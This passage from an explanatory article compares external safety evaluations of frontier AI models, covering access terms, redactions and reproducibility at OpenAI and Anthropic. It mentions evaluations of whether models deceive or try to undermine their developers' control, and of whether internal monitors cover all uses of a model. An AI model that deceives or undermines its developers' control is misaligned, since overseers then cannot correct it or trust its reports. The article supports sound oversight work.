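| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
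| Redactions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist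 yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

### Trusting an evaluator and rerunning a test

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of METR's first reports under the new arrangement with Anthropic, METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers gain an outside judgment, but they have to take part of its basis on trust because METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a good deal of other unpublished data. Someone who had read only the public report would have had less basis for disagreeing with Anthropic about the threshold.

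The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter more as a result, because readers cannot judge whether METR chose the best one.

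An earlier review had stricter terms but no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they saw much less, because they based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare the independence of two evaluations, since evaluators with more access will usually see more that the company wants to keep private.

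When a test is public, readers don't need to trust the person who ran it. They can run it again, and if the original researcher made a mistake, the numbers will differ. People could discover that one set of official answers in HELM was empty without questioning the maintainers' competence. With a private evaluation, readers depend on the evaluator to notice such a mistake. They also have to trust that the evaluator is competent and independent, that the company supplied the relevant evidence, and that the redactions hide nothing that would change the conclusion.

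Disclosure can help readers decide how much confidence to have in a report, but it doesn't help anyone find errors in the report's calculations. Transluce plans to list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz quotes a term under which Apollo Research can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

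Still, a rerun would not answer all of evaluators' questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Someone who downloaded the finished weights could measure an attack success rate, but would need access to the company to find out whether its monitors had covered all internal uses.

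Parts of these evaluations could still become reproducible. Because Transluce can publish results only on released models, outsiders should be able to query the same models, at least until OpenAI changes or withdraws them. They will not have the internal tests or the models' unedited reasoning, which Transluce can read. Evaluators could also run a fixed version of a public benchmark on an unreleased model and publish the settings. Others could then check the method on open models, but would have to take the unreleased model's score on trust.

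A second evaluator with the same access could also check that score, so someone other than the company could reproduce it even if the public could not. At present, the assessors at OpenAI are mostly working on different questions, so they will seldom check one another's results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a related point, reported by EconoTimes, that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
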